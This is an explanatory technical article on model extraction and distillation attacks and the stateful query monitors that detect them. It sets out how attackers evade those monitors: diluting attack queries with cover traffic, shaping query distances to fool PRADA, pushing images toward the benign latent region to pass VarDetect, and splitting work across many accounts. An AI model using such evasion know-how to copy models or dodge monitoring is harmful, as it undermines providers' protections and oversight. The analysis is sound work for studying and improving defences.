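# Model extraction attacks that imitate ordinary query traffic, and what the imitation costs

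## What does a monitor see in one account's queries, and what does it mean to look ordinary?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by querying it and training another model on its answers. The original is called the victim model and the copy the substitute model. The attacker doesn't need the victim's code or parameters, only access to its API, the interface through which customers send inputs and receive predictions. Copying a model avoids much of the cost of labelling data and developing one independently, and the attacker can also use the copy to test inputs meant to fool the original. With large language models, the practice is usually called distillation, which is in itself a legitimate training method. Some providers monitor each account's queries for statistics that honest customers rarely produce. An attacker who knows this can try to make the queries resemble honest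 ones, but doing so requires more queries or makes the copy worse.

In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) attacked an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. This victim labelled 94.36% of test images correctly. The attacker had none of the victim's training photographs, so it sent the victim 50,000 images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred other classes, and trained a substitute network on those images and the victim's answers. When the victim returned its full list of class probabilities, the substitute reached 79.86% accuracy and 81.36% agreement, the share of test images on which it gave the same answer as the victim. When the victim returned only the winning label, accuracy fell to 66.88% and agreement to 67.98%. A different attacker, who started from a few genuine CIFAR-10 photographs and made more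 by altering them slightly by computer, reached only 41% accuracy with the same number of queries, even with the probabilities. Queries that use real images or text, as the first attacker's did, are called natural, and those that the attacker generates or alters are called synthetic.

### Why the account and not the single query

Each of the 50,000 natural queries in that example is an unremarkable photograph on its own. A customer of a ten-class classifier might well send it a picture of a bicycle, by mistake or out of curiosity. Suspicious text queries are no easier to identify individually. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, note that extraction queries against language models draw on encyclopedia-like prose, reading-comprehension prompts and medical questions, which honest users also send. They also tested two existing methods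 for spotting odd inputs on individual extraction queries. One scored 49.5 and the other 70.1, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example, close to real traffic, of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights with complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow capability suggest a distillation attack.

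A monitor also has practical reasons to ignore isolated odd queries. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) observe in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* that honest users sometimes send strange inputs, and that an alarm for each one would overwhelm a security team. A single strange query also does little harm, since it gives the attacker only one training example.

A stateful monitor stores each account's queries, or a summary of them, and computes a single score from them, usually over a window of recent queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as a function of the queries and the victim model, with an alarm whenever its value passes a threshold. To avoid the alarm, an attacker only has to keep the score from passing that threshold. Attackers can also defeat per-account monitoring by dividing the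 work among many accounts, as in the campaigns Anthropic reported, which used about 24,000, but that is a separate problem from imitation within one account.

### Three ways to score an account

PRADA, the first such monitor for neural networks, measures how an account's queries lie relative to one another. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, start from a fact of geometry: the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as the space of all images of a given size, follows something close to a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They expected honest queries to behave in much the same way. An attacker who makes synthetic queries by pushing existing images a fixed step produces distances that pile up at a few values. For each new query the monitor notes the class that the victim assigned, finds the nearest among the earlier queries it has kept for that class, and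 stores the distance. Once it has more than 100 distances it drops the extreme ones (more than three standard deviations from the mean) and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a standard test of normality:

$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\,d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, d̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from where the sorted values of a normal sample tend to fall. A W near 1 means the distances look normally distributed. The alarm sounds when W drops below a threshold δ. W does not directly depend on what the images show.

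VarDetect, the monitor of Pal and colleagues, compares the account with a reference set, the data that the monitor treats as ordinary. Its first component is an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short vector of 32 numbers, its position in a "latent space". Pal and colleagues train the encoder (part of a modified variational autoencoder) so that the victim's own training images land around one point in that space and noise-corrupted copies of them around another. The account's last 100 queries pass through the encoder, and the monitor measures how far they lie from the training images by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For sets X and Y of m and n vectors, the usual estimate of its square, which Liu and colleagues also use, is

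$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}$$

The function k is a similarity score. Both groups build it from Gaussian kernels, terms of the form exp(−‖x−y‖²/2σ²), which equal 1 for identical vectors and fade towards 0 as the vectors move apart. The first two terms are the average similarity inside each set and the third is twice the average similarity between them. If both sets come from the same source the terms nearly cancel. VarDetect raises its alarm when the MMD, unsquared, exceeds δ. (The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes PRADA as an MMD test too. That is a slip: PRADA has no reference set to compare with.)

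HODA, from Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, looks at the mix of easy and hard inputs. The provider saves copies of the victim at several stages of its training, five in the lighter version, and shows every incoming query to all of them. The query's hardness degree is the stage from which the predicted label no longer changes. If the first saved copy answers "cat" and the other four answer "dog", the label settles at the second copy and the hardness degree is 1, since the count starts at 0. The monitor keeps a histogram of these degrees for each account, H_u, and compares it with a normal histogram H_n from data like the victim's own, by the Pearson distance:

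$$\mathrm{PD}(H_u,H_n)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H_u,H_n)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_n}$$

The distance is 0 for identical shapes and 2 for opposite shapes, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds δ. Very few extraction queries are easy for the victim model, because it never trained on anything much like them. Hardness here depends on both the input and the model, so it can't be judged from the image alone. For example, most CIFAR-10 test images are easy for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and hard for one trained on CIFAR-100.

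An account looks ordinary to a monitor when its score stays on the side of the threshold that raises no alarm, and the three monitors score accounts against different standards. PRADA's standard is a mathematical shape. VarDetect and HODA use the victim's own kind of data, so their "ordinary customer" is someone who sends images like those in the training set, whether or not real customers do. Liu and colleagues use past honest queries instead. An account can therefore pass one monitor and fail another. The attacker with 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs gives PRADA little evidence, since no fixed step links one photograph to the next, but VarDetect and HODA are designed to detect the mismatch between those photographs and the victim's domain.

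### Where the threshold comes from

A provider can set the threshold for each of these monitors without examples of attacks. Juuti and colleagues propose a training period with only honest queries, after which the provider picks the largest δ that would have caused no false alarm. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues draw 40,000 random sequences of normal images and set δ to the largest distance among them. Liu and colleagues compare pairs of honest batches and use the 95th percentile of the scores as the threshold. Pal and colleagues leave the choice to the provider's security team, which can set several thresholds with increasingly severe alarms.

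Honest accounts vary, which makes it difficult to set a threshold. In the PRADA experiments, a threshold of 0.96 gave no false alarms for a classifier of handwritten digits, but a classifier of German traffic signs needed 0.87. One simulated honest customer of the traffic-sign classifier was a car that repeatedly photographs the same sign as it approaches, and the distances between those pictures are far from normally distributed. At 0.87, one of the four attacks went undetected. At 0.94, the monitor detected it after 440 queries, but the car's pictures then set off many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliably deployable in every setting.

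VarDetect shows the same trade-off on traffic signs, though it flags fewer users as its threshold δ rises. At δ = 0.25, it flagged honest users who sent signs from classes missing from the training data. At 0.5, it accepted those users and still caught all three types of attacker. At 1.0, it failed to catch an attacker who sent unrelated web photographs.

A provider with many customers has a strong reason to choose a lenient threshold. On five of their test cases, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold from the 95th percentile of honest scores to the 90th. Detection of windows in which 5% of the queries were hostile rose from 74.4% to 83.6%, but the false positive rate, the share of honest windows that raise an alarm, rose from 0.0% to 1.6%. At that rate, 100,000 honest windows would produce 1,600 alarms to investigate. Some of those alarms would be hard to dismiss even on inspection. In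 *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that honest customers running a whole benchmark of mathematics questions on a model set off a monitor of groups of accounts about as often as distillation did.

Any change that avoids flagging honest outliers also widens the range of scores that raise no alarm, and an attacker's score may fall anywhere in that range. With a fixed statistic and a fixed window, a provider can therefore lower its false positive rate only by leaving more room for imitation. Longer windows can reduce this tradeoff, because honest accounts' scores vary less when each is based on more queries.

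### The attacker who knows the monitor

An adaptive attacker knows how the monitor works and changes the attack to avoid its alarm. Juuti and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. Their simulated attacker knows the full detection algorithm and the threshold δ, which a provider would try to keep secret. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because a monitor that depends on a secret threshold fails once the threshold is leaked or guessed.

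Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows and can access, and claims of robustness depend on that assumption. Pal and colleagues test one attacker who knows about the stored window of queries and spaces out the hostile ones, and another who has complete access to the encoder. The attacker in the HODA tests is weaker. It knows the method and has 1,000 normal images, but it lacks the saved copies of the victim model and the normal histogram, so it cannot measure how hard its own queries are.

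PRADA relies on deviations from the distribution of honest queries. Juuti and colleagues found that it "can be circumvented if the attacker mimics such distributions", and they left robustness against this stronger attacker to future work.

### Attack share and query multiplier

The simplest way to imitate ordinary traffic is to add cover queries, whose only purpose is to make the account look ordinary. The attack share, ρ, is the fraction of the account's queries that serve the extraction. The query multiplier, 1/ρ, is the total number of queries sent for each one that serves the extraction. In the CIFAR-10 example, an attack share of 10% means a multiplier of 10. The attacker can send 500,000 queries to get the same 50,000 training examples, or keep to 50,000 queries and train on 5,000.

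Published figures come in several forms, and it is easy to be off by one when converting between them. An overhead of +300% means three cover queries for each useful one, so the total number of queries is multiplied by 4.

| Source | Figure as printed | Query multiplier | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juuti and colleagues | overhead of +300% to +1000% | 4 to 11 | 25% to 9% |
| Pal and colleagues | "dilution factor" of 25% to 15%, overhead of 4× to 6.67× | 4 to 6.67 | 25% to 15% |
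| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | 90% normal samples | 10 | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues | attacker fraction of 50% to 5% | 2 to 20 | 50% to 5% |

The rows share a scale but are not directly comparable. The PRADA figures estimate how much cover traffic is needed to prevent an alarm. They are lower bounds, because Juuti and colleagues put suitable distances into the calculation without producing images that have them. The VarDetect figures are for attack shares at which VarDetect still raised an alarm, so an attacker would have to exceed the listed 4 to 6.67 to stay hidden. The last two rows are just mixtures that the researchers chose to test.

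For a monitor based on MMD, the effect of cover queries follows from the definition. Liu and colleagues model a window under attack as a mixture, (1−ρ)P_b + ρP_a, where P_b is the distribution of honest queries and P_a that of attack queries. MMD is the distance between the average features of two distributions. The average of the mixture has moved away from the honest average by exactly the fraction ρ of the way to the attack average, so

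$$\mathrm{MMD}\big((1-\rho)P_b+\rho P_a,\;P_b\big)=\rho\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(P_a,P_b)$$

If we ignore sampling noise and assume that the cover queries match the reference set, the alarm stays silent as long as the attack share ρ is below δ/MMD(P_a, P_b). Doubling the threshold δ doubles the attack share that goes unnoticed and halves the multiplier. The VarDetect results roughly fit this. On small pictures of clothing, all three undiluted attacks scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so at δ = 0.25 the critical share should be between 10% and 17%. Pal and colleagues found that a share of 15% raised the alarm and 5% did not.

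The other strategies each reduce one factor of the product ρ · MMD(P_a, P_b). Cover queries reduce ρ, while real data close to the victim's domain reduces MMD(P_a, P_b) because the attack queries themselves then resemble the reference set. An attacker with such data may need little or no cover. In HODA's terms, the data contains more of the easy inputs that extraction queries usually lack.

An attacker can target the statistic more directly by shaping the queries. Against PRADA, the attacker varies the size of the alterations so that nearest-neighbour distances form a bell curve instead of clustering, or adds cover queries at the distances where the curve has too few. An innocent-looking cover image does not help if it falls at the wrong distance. Against VarDetect, the attacker adjusts each image until the encoder places it near the training data.

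Spreading queries over time changes only which ones fall into the same window. How much this helps the attacker depends on how the monitor counts queries. VarDetect's window holds the last 100 queries regardless of how long they took to arrive, so a pause has no effect unless other queries arrive during it. PRADA keeps its stored distances indefinitely.

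## How many ordinary queries must be mixed in before the alarm stays silent?

The attacker sends the same extraction queries as before and adds ordinary ones, called cover queries, so that a statistic computed over the whole window moves back towards its usual value. In the mixture model, the window's distribution changes from P_a, the distribution of attack queries, to (1−ρ)P_b + ρP_a, where P_b is the distribution of honest queries and ρ is the attack share. The formula doesn't depend on who sent the ordinary queries. Liu and colleagues also apply it to the pooled traffic of several customers, and Pal and colleagues point out that their test of mixing covers an account shared by several people, only some of whom are hostile.

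An attacker who needs n useful queries must send n/ρ in total, of which n(1−ρ)/ρ are cover. For 50,000 useful queries, the number used in the CIFAR-10 example, this gives:

| Attack share | Query multiplier | Total queries | Cover queries | Useful queries if the total stays at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 12,500 |
| 15% | 6.67 | 333,333 | 283,333 | 7,500 |
| 5% | 20 | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 2,500 |

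The number of ordinary queries needed rises steeply as the attack share gets small. Lowering the share from 25% to 15% adds about 133,000 queries, and lowering it from 15% to 5% adds about 667,000. A provider therefore gains much more from catching small attack shares than from catching moderate ones slightly better.

The order of the queries also matters. If attack queries make up 15% of an attacker's traffic and are mixed in at random, a window of 100 queries contains 15 of them on average, but about one window in ten contains 20 or more. A single window over the detector's threshold is enough to raise an alarm. Spacing the attack queries evenly removes this variation, and the published tests generally assume that the attacker does this.

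### VarDetect: a distance that shrinks with the attack share

In 2021, Pal and colleagues tested mixing on classifiers of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN) and German traffic signs. Their "spaced-out" attacker alternates a few attack queries with ordinary images of the kind the victim model classifies. At an attack share of 10%, for example, it sends 10 attack queries followed by 90 ordinary ones, so every window of 100 consecutive queries contains exactly 10 attack queries. The attack queries were images of random pixels, slightly altered genuine images, or unrelated web photographs.

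Pal and colleagues ran each attack with attack queries making up 5%, 15% and 25% of the total. With the threshold at 0.25, VarDetect detected all three attacks at 15% on clothing and house numbers. On traffic signs, it missed the attack using web photographs at 15% but detected it at 25%. On clothing, it missed all three attacks at 5%.

Pal and colleagues' multiplier of 4 to 6.67 comes from the shares of 25% and 15%, which VarDetect still detected. The multiplier needed to avoid detection on clothing is therefore between 6.67 and 20. For web photographs sent to the traffic-sign classifier, it is between 4 and 6.67.

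A fairly simple calculation explains the exception on traffic signs. With no ordinary queries mixed in, the web photographs raised an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.0, so their distance from the training data was between those values. MMD shrinks in proportion to ρ, so a 15% share should reduce the distance to between 0.075 and 0.15, well under 0.25. The same calculation predicts a miss on house numbers, but VarDetect raised the alarm there. Proportionality is only a rough guide, probably because VarDetect compares random draws of 20 queries at a time, and two samples that small differ even when they come from the same source, which raises every score. Pal and colleagues also measured the undiluted distances on models trained with half the classes left out.

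The main text of the paper gives a threshold of 0.25 for these runs, but an appendix gives 0.5. The lower figure is more plausible because undiluted attacks on the clothing classifier scored between 1.5 and 2.5. An attack diluted to a 15% share should therefore score about 0.2 to 0.4, which would not reach 0.5.

For both clothing and traffic signs, a threshold of 0.25 also flags honest users who send images from classes missing from the training data.

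### FDINet: a share of votes

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that labels each query hostile or honest. For every class, the provider selects 20 to 100 training images that the victim model classifies with high confidence. When a query arrives, FDINet measures its distance from the selected images of its predicted class, using the victim's internal activations at five depths of the network. A small classifier then labels the query based on these distances. The account's score is the proportion of queries in a batch that are labelled hostile, and the alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold τ.

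In the cover-query test, the attacker knew FDINet's algorithm and threshold and wanted answers to 50,000 useful queries. Yao and colleagues raised the share of benign images in batches of 50 by ten percentage points at a time until FDINet accepted the batch. They did this for six attacks on each of four classifiers.

The paper reports an increased overhead of +252.06% to +581.27%, but these figures count all queries, including the original 50,000. For one attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier, the paper's table lists 128,924 additional queries and an overhead of +357.85%. The additional queries are 258% of the original 50,000, while the total of 178,924 is 357.85%. The table's lowest entry is also 250.05%, slightly below the minimum given in the text. With both corrections, the additional queries come to between 150% and 481% of the original ones, and the total is 2.50 to 5.81 times the original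 number.

| Classifier attacked | Threshold τ | Query multiplier | Attack share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.47 | 2.55 to 4.27 | 39% to 23% |
| Traffic signs | 0.77 | 3.40 to 3.59 | 29% to 28% |
| Faces | 0.33 | 2.52 to 5.81 | 40% to 17% |
| Skin lesions | 0.51 | 2.50 to 2.99 | 40% to 33% |

The mixture model gives a prediction for this kind of monitor as well. If a proportion v_a of attack queries and v_b of honest queries get a hostile vote, the average score of a mixed batch is ρv_a + (1−ρ)v_b. It stays below the threshold as long as

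$$\rho<\frac{\tau-v_b}{v_a-v_b}$$

On faces, honest batches scored no more than 17.4% on average. If every attack query draws a hostile vote, the formula allows attack queries to make up about 19% of the traffic, a multiplier of 5.3. Five of the six attacks needed a multiplier between 4.8 and 5.8. But on traffic signs, with honest batches at 44.2% and attack batches at 96.1%, the formula predicts a multiplier of 1.6, less than half of what the test found. Individual batches may vary enough that the attacker needs a wider margin, but averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

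Two features of the test may make it overstate how many ordinary queries the disguise needs. First, the test used coarse steps for the cover proportion. A proportion of 50% gives a multiplier of 2 and 60% gives 2.5, so an attack that needed 52% would count as 2.5. Second, for three of the four classifiers, FDINet's training examples of suspicious images came from the same collections that the attackers with natural photographs used, although the individual images differed. A provider wouldn't normally know which collection an attacker will choose.

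Even so, natural photographs were the easiest to hide. Knockoff Net, an attack that queries the victim with photographs from another collection, had the lowest multiplier on all four classifiers.

### HODA: a histogram that needs many queries

HODA, a monitor developed by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, compares the account's histogram of easy and hard queries with a normal histogram. An attack should be harder to detect if a larger share of its samples are normal, and easier to detect if HODA has a longer record of queries.

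Both effects follow from its distance measure. Suppose, for simplicity, that the attack histogram has the same spread as the normal one and no correlation with it. The Pearson distance of the mixture is then

$$\mathrm{PD}=1-\frac{1-\rho}{\sqrt{(1-\rho)^2+\rho^2}}$$

The score is 1 for an undisguised attack, 0.29 when attack queries make up 50% of the traffic, 0.05 at 25% and 0.006 at 10%. For a small attack share ρ, it is close to ρ²/2. Diluting an undisguised attack tenfold cuts the score by a factor of about 160, whereas the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) would fall by a factor of 10.

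Honest scores also shrink as the record grows, because random variation in a histogram of n honest queries produces a Pearson distance roughly proportional to 1/n. The provider can therefore set a tighter threshold for longer records and detect the attack once n is large compared with 1/ρ². If the attacker halves the attack share ρ, HODA needs about four times as many queries to detect the attack. Even a late alarm would be useful. If it sounded after 4,000 queries at an attack share of 10%, the attacker would have received only 400 useful answers, less than 1% of the 50,000 in the earlier example.

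### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference arises because the FDINet figures, unlike VarDetect's, are for attack shares that the monitor accepted. Measured the same way, the attacker needed at least 6.67 queries per useful one to hide from VarDetect on clothing images, and between 2.50 and 5.81 to hide from FDINet. This doesn't establish that VarDetect is the better monitor, because the victims, the attacks and the false alarms were all different. On CIFAR-10, FDINet wrongly flagged up to 4.1% of honest batches of 50. At that rate, an honest customer who sent 5,000 images would set off about four alarms.

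The number of ordinary queries needed depends as much on the distance between the attack queries and the reference set as on the monitor. PRADA is an extreme case because it has no reference set. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, mixed CIFAR-100 photographs with 10%, 20% and 30% of CIFAR-10 images and found that PRADA's histograms were insensitive to the change. Yao and colleagues tested PRADA on two attacks that used natural photographs against CIFAR-10, in batches of 500. It flagged 28% and 39% of the attack batches and 36% of honest batches, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. An attacker with natural photographs therefore needs no cover queries against such a monitor, which makes the multiplier 1. Juuti and colleagues' estimate that evading PRADA takes 300% to 1000% more queries applies to attacks with altered images, which need cover queries to restore the distribution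 of distances between queries.

The number of queries examined for each decision also differs. Using windows of 1,500 text queries, Liu and colleagues detected 59% of the windows in which only 5% of queries were hostile.

### The supply of ordinary samples

All these calculations assume that the cover queries match what the monitor treats as ordinary. If they come from another distribution P_c, the window follows (1−ρ)P_c + ρP_a. As the attacker adds more cover, the window's distance from the reference set approaches MMD(P_c, P_b) instead of zero. If MMD(P_c, P_b) is above the threshold, no amount of cover will silence the alarm.

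Attackers who copy a classifier with unrelated or synthetic images usually do so because they lack suitable ones, so they also tend to have few ordinary images to mix in. If an attacker has H ordinary images and uses each once, they can hide only Hρ/(1−ρ) attack queries, where ρ is the attack queries' share of the total. With 1,000 ordinary images, that is 333 attack queries at a share of 25%, 176 at 15% and 53 at 5%. To hide 50,000 attack queries at a share of 15%, the attacker would have to send each of those images about 283 times.

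Repeating images on that scale barely changes the statistics discussed so far. For a similarity score with a maximum of 1, a random stock of H ordinary images typically lies within about 1/√H of the distribution it came from. For 1,000 images that is 0.03, which is too small to matter at most thresholds. HODA's histogram counts a repeated easy image the same way as a new one.

However, a provider can look for the repetition itself. Mei and colleagues suggest watching for an unusual number of nearly identical feature vectors, which would also reveal an attacker who slightly alters each copy. They did not test this check, which would need its own allowance for legitimate repetition, such as a car's repeated pictures of one traffic sign.

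Mei and colleagues tested an attacker with a small stock of images from the victim's domain. Their monitor compares the last 16 or 32 queries with the victim's training data, class by class, and returns random labels if the account looks suspicious. On CIFAR-10, they mixed 5,000 images from the victim's domain into an attack with CIFAR-100 photographs. Without a defence, the copy reached 89.44% accuracy. With the defence, it reached 27.46%, while a copy trained on the 5,000 images alone reached 70.48%, so the attacker would have done better without the CIFAR-100 photographs.

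This is good evidence that mixing in a few ordinary queries doesn't hide an attack. It doesn't show how many would be enough, because Mei and colleagues limited the ordinary queries to about a tenth of the number of attack queries or less, whereas attackers needed ordinary queries to make up at least 60% of the whole batch to evade FDINet.

The 70.48% also shows that the multiplier 1/ρ can overstate the attacker's overhead, because it counts every cover query as wasted. The first time an attacker sends an image from the victim's domain, the answer provides a useful training example as well as cover, so an attacker with a large stock of such images wastes fewer queries than 1/ρ suggests. An attacker who repeats a small stock wastes close to the full number, since a second answer to the same image usually adds nothing. Even new cover queries can be wasted. When Khilar padded extraction campaigns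 with ordinary chat prompts, the added prompts did nothing for the mathematical skill the copy was meant to acquire.

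## Can queries be shaped so that the monitor's distances look normal?

An attacker can also change the extraction queries themselves, or choose cover queries by their distance from other queries instead of by their content. PRADA is the natural target for both methods because its score depends only on distances.

### Where the spikes come from

Most of the attacks that Juuti and colleagues tested start from a few genuine images and alter them to make more. In the simplest, which they call Papernot after the researcher behind it, the attacker moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount λ, in whichever direction most reduces the current copy's confidence in the victim's label. If an image has n pixel values, the altered image x′ always lies at the same distance from the original x:

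$$\lVert x'-x\rVert=\sqrt{n\lambda^2}=\lambda\sqrt{n}$$

A handwritten digit in these tests has 784 pixel values, so the distance is 28λ for every digit. It may be somewhat shorter if some pixels are already black or white and can't change further. PRADA measures the distance from a query to its nearest neighbour, which is often the image that the attacker has just altered. Many queries therefore have nearly the same distance, which produces a spike in the histogram. The distances outside the spike come mostly from the genuine images at the start.

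The timing of the alarms supports this account. The attacker began with ten genuine images per class, for a total of 100 digits or 430 traffic signs. PRADA detected the Papernot attack after 120 queries on digits and 430 on traffic signs, almost as soon as the altered images began. Another attack, Tramer, starts with 5,000 images of random pixels and then searches along the lines between them. PRADA raised no alarm during the random phase but detected the attack after 5,560 queries on digits and 5,020 on traffic signs.

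An attacker could try to hide a spike by changing the step size λ to move it toward the middle of the bell curve, where it distorts the curve less than at the edge. The attacker could also vary the alterations, for example by adding noise, to spread the spike over a range of distances.

### A large step that went undetected

Juuti and colleagues also designed an attack called T-RND, which pushes each image towards a randomly chosen class in several small moves. Pixels can move by different amounts, so the distances vary more than in the Papernot attack. On traffic signs, PRADA missed T-RND at thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90. At 0.94, it detected the attack ten queries after the genuine images ran out.

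The attacker used a large total step of 64/255, about a quarter of the brightness range. According to Juuti and colleagues, this happened to put the altered signs about as far apart as genuine ones. The same step did not help on digits, where PRADA detected T-RND after 130 to 140 queries. A step size that hides an attack on one kind of image may therefore not hide it on another.

The stricter threshold of 0.94 causes more false alarms than the published rate of 0.1% suggests. Juuti and colleagues divided each simulated honest customer's 6,000 queries into 120 blocks of 50 and counted the blocks with at least one alarm. If alarms fell independently at 0.1% per block, an honest account of that size would have about an 11% chance of at least one alarm. The 0.1% also leaves out the many false alarms from the car approaching traffic signs. Its pictures of the same sign lie close together and those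 of different signs lie far apart, so its distances deviate from a bell curve much as an attacker's do. None of the three thresholds reported for traffic signs catches T-RND without also flagging the car.

Yao and colleagues later tested PRADA on traffic signs in batches of 500 queries, with a threshold of 0.93. It flagged 97% of the T-RND batches, but also 9% of the benign batches.

### What the step size does to the copy

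An attacker can't choose the step size for concealment alone, because it also determines what the copy learns from the victim's answers. The victim will usually give a very slightly altered image the same label as the original, so the attacker learns little from the query. A larger step is more likely to cross the boundary between two classes, which helps the attacker locate it. But if the step is too large, the image no longer resembles those the victim receives in practice, and its label is of little use for learning how the victim classifies them.

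On digits, the larger step made a better copy. With about 100,000 queries, T-RND reached 96.7% agreement using a step of 25.5/255 and 97.9% using 64/255. On traffic signs, the larger step lowered agreement from 50.8% to 47.6%, with rare signs weighted the same as common ones. But when the attacker used the copy to design images that the victim would mistake for a particular wrong sign, the larger step raised the success rate from about 76% to about 85%.

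Whether using the undetected attack meant a worse result therefore depends on what the attacker wanted. Juuti and colleagues chose the large step because it helped fool the victim, so an attacker with that goal gave up nothing to evade PRADA at the 0.87 threshold. An attacker who wanted the most faithful copy of the traffic-sign classifier would have preferred Color, a simpler attack that shifts an image's colour channels. Color reached 62.5% agreement, but PRADA caught it at all three thresholds. Switching to the undetected attack would have lowered agreement by about 15 percentage points.

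### Cover queries at chosen distances

The attacker can also keep the original attack and use cover queries to fill in the rest of the bell curve around the spikes. Juuti and colleagues calculated how many cover queries this would take.

| Classifier | Attack | Extraction queries | Cover queries | Query multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 | 9.9 |
| Digits | T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 4.0 |
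| Digits | Tramer | 10,000 | 79,980 | 9.0 |
| Traffic signs | Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 | 7.2 |
| Traffic signs | T-RND (threshold 0.94) | 6,680 | 19,986 | 4.0 |
| Traffic signs | Tramer | 10,000 | 99,990 | 11.0 |
| Traffic signs | Color | 6,680 | 39,972 | 7.0 |

T-RND needs the least cover on both classifiers, probably because its distances are less concentrated to begin with. Its traffic-sign figure applies only at the stricter threshold, since the attack needs no cover at 0.87 or 0.90.

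The extraction queries in the table are also a small part of a full attack. The Papernot attack reached 95.1% agreement on digits with 102,400 queries. If the full attack needed cover queries in the same proportion, it would take about a million queries in total.

These figures are lower bounds for the listed attacks, because they assume ideal distances. For each distance, a real attacker has to find an image that the victim assigns to the intended class and whose nearest neighbour among the earlier queries in that class is that far away. Placing an image far from one earlier query isn't enough, because another may be closer, and every query that PRADA keeps makes the class more crowded. The attacker also has to send the cover queries alongside the extraction queries, because PRADA recalculates its score after every query.

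Not every method of evading PRADA requires the overhead shown in the table. An attacker whose extraction queries already have suitable distances needs no cover queries, as with T-RND on traffic signs.

### Why random noise failed

Juuti and colleagues tried to produce real cover images in four ways, and PRADA detected the attack each time. They first used images of random noise, then genuine images of the desired class with noise added. In both cases the cover queries formed one peak in the histogram and the extraction queries another, with a gap between them.

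The geometry of images with many pixels probably explains the second peak. Suppose a genuine image lies at distance d₀ from its nearest neighbour, and the attacker adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n pixel values. Its distance from that neighbour becomes approximately

$$d\approx\sqrt{d_0^2+n\sigma^2}$$

Noise of a fixed strength produces its own spike in the distances, because its total size hardly varies even though it is random in every pixel. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each of n pixel values, the total size is close to σ√n. It typically deviates by only 1/√(2n) of that value, which is 2.5% for a digit and 1.3% for a colour traffic sign with 3,072 pixel values.

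In the third attempt, the attacker accepted only cover images whose distances fell within one or two standard deviations of the average. When the noise is weak, d₀ dominates the formula, so the distance depends too much on where the genuine image underneath lies. When the noise is strong enough to overcome this, σ√n dominates and the separate peak returns.

Finally, the attacker generated noisy images and submitted one only if it would keep PRADA's score at or above the threshold. This worked for about 50 images. After that, the attacker had to test thousands of candidates to find one valid image, and Juuti and colleagues judged the search too slow. The attacker never sends the rejected candidates to the victim, so the search was limited by computation. An attacker with more computing power or a better search method might therefore find more valid images. All four attempts relied on random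 noise, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who calculates an image to fit a chosen distance.

Random noise produces two peaks in the distribution of distances only when the attacker mixes it with other kinds of query. PRADA does not flag an account that sends only random pixels, and Juuti and colleagues included such accounts among their simulated honest customers. *ES Attack* (2020) describes an extraction method in which the attacker starts each query as random noise and refines it by optimisation. PRADA flagged none of this method's first 300,000 queries against a digit classifier.

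The paper's explanation is that the images start from a normal distribution, which makes the distances between them too small for PRADA to detect. Small distances alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every distance by the same number changes the numerator and denominator of PRADA's formula equally and leaves the score unchanged. More likely, the distances formed a single smooth hump because the queries all came from the same process.

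This disguise needed no cover queries, but the attack still used around 120 million queries, more than a thousand times the 102,400 in the Papernot attack. Most of the 120 million were needed because the attacker had no genuine images to start from, not because it had to avoid PRADA. The copy labelled 92.03% of test digits correctly, against 99.10% for the victim. A provider that limited the number of queries per account would stop this attack without looking at distances.

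### Moving queries towards the benign region

To evade VarDetect, the attacker has to change where the encoder places each image. Pal and colleagues tested an attacker who had complete access to the encoder and knew the point around which it was trained to place ordinary images. The attacker calculated how each pixel affected the distance to that point, changed every pixel by a small fixed step, and repeated the process.

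They tested this attack on handwritten digits with all three kinds of query: random pixels, modified genuine images and unrelated photographs. They tried five step sizes, from 0.0001 to 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with up to 5,000 repetitions. VarDetect still detected the altered queries at a threshold of 0.25, and the attack failed in every setting.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the search failed to find images that would have passed even though it could have reached them. With a step of 0.001 and 5,000 repetitions, a pixel could cross the whole brightness range five times. The attacker could therefore have turned any query into something very close to a genuine digit, which VarDetect is designed to accept.

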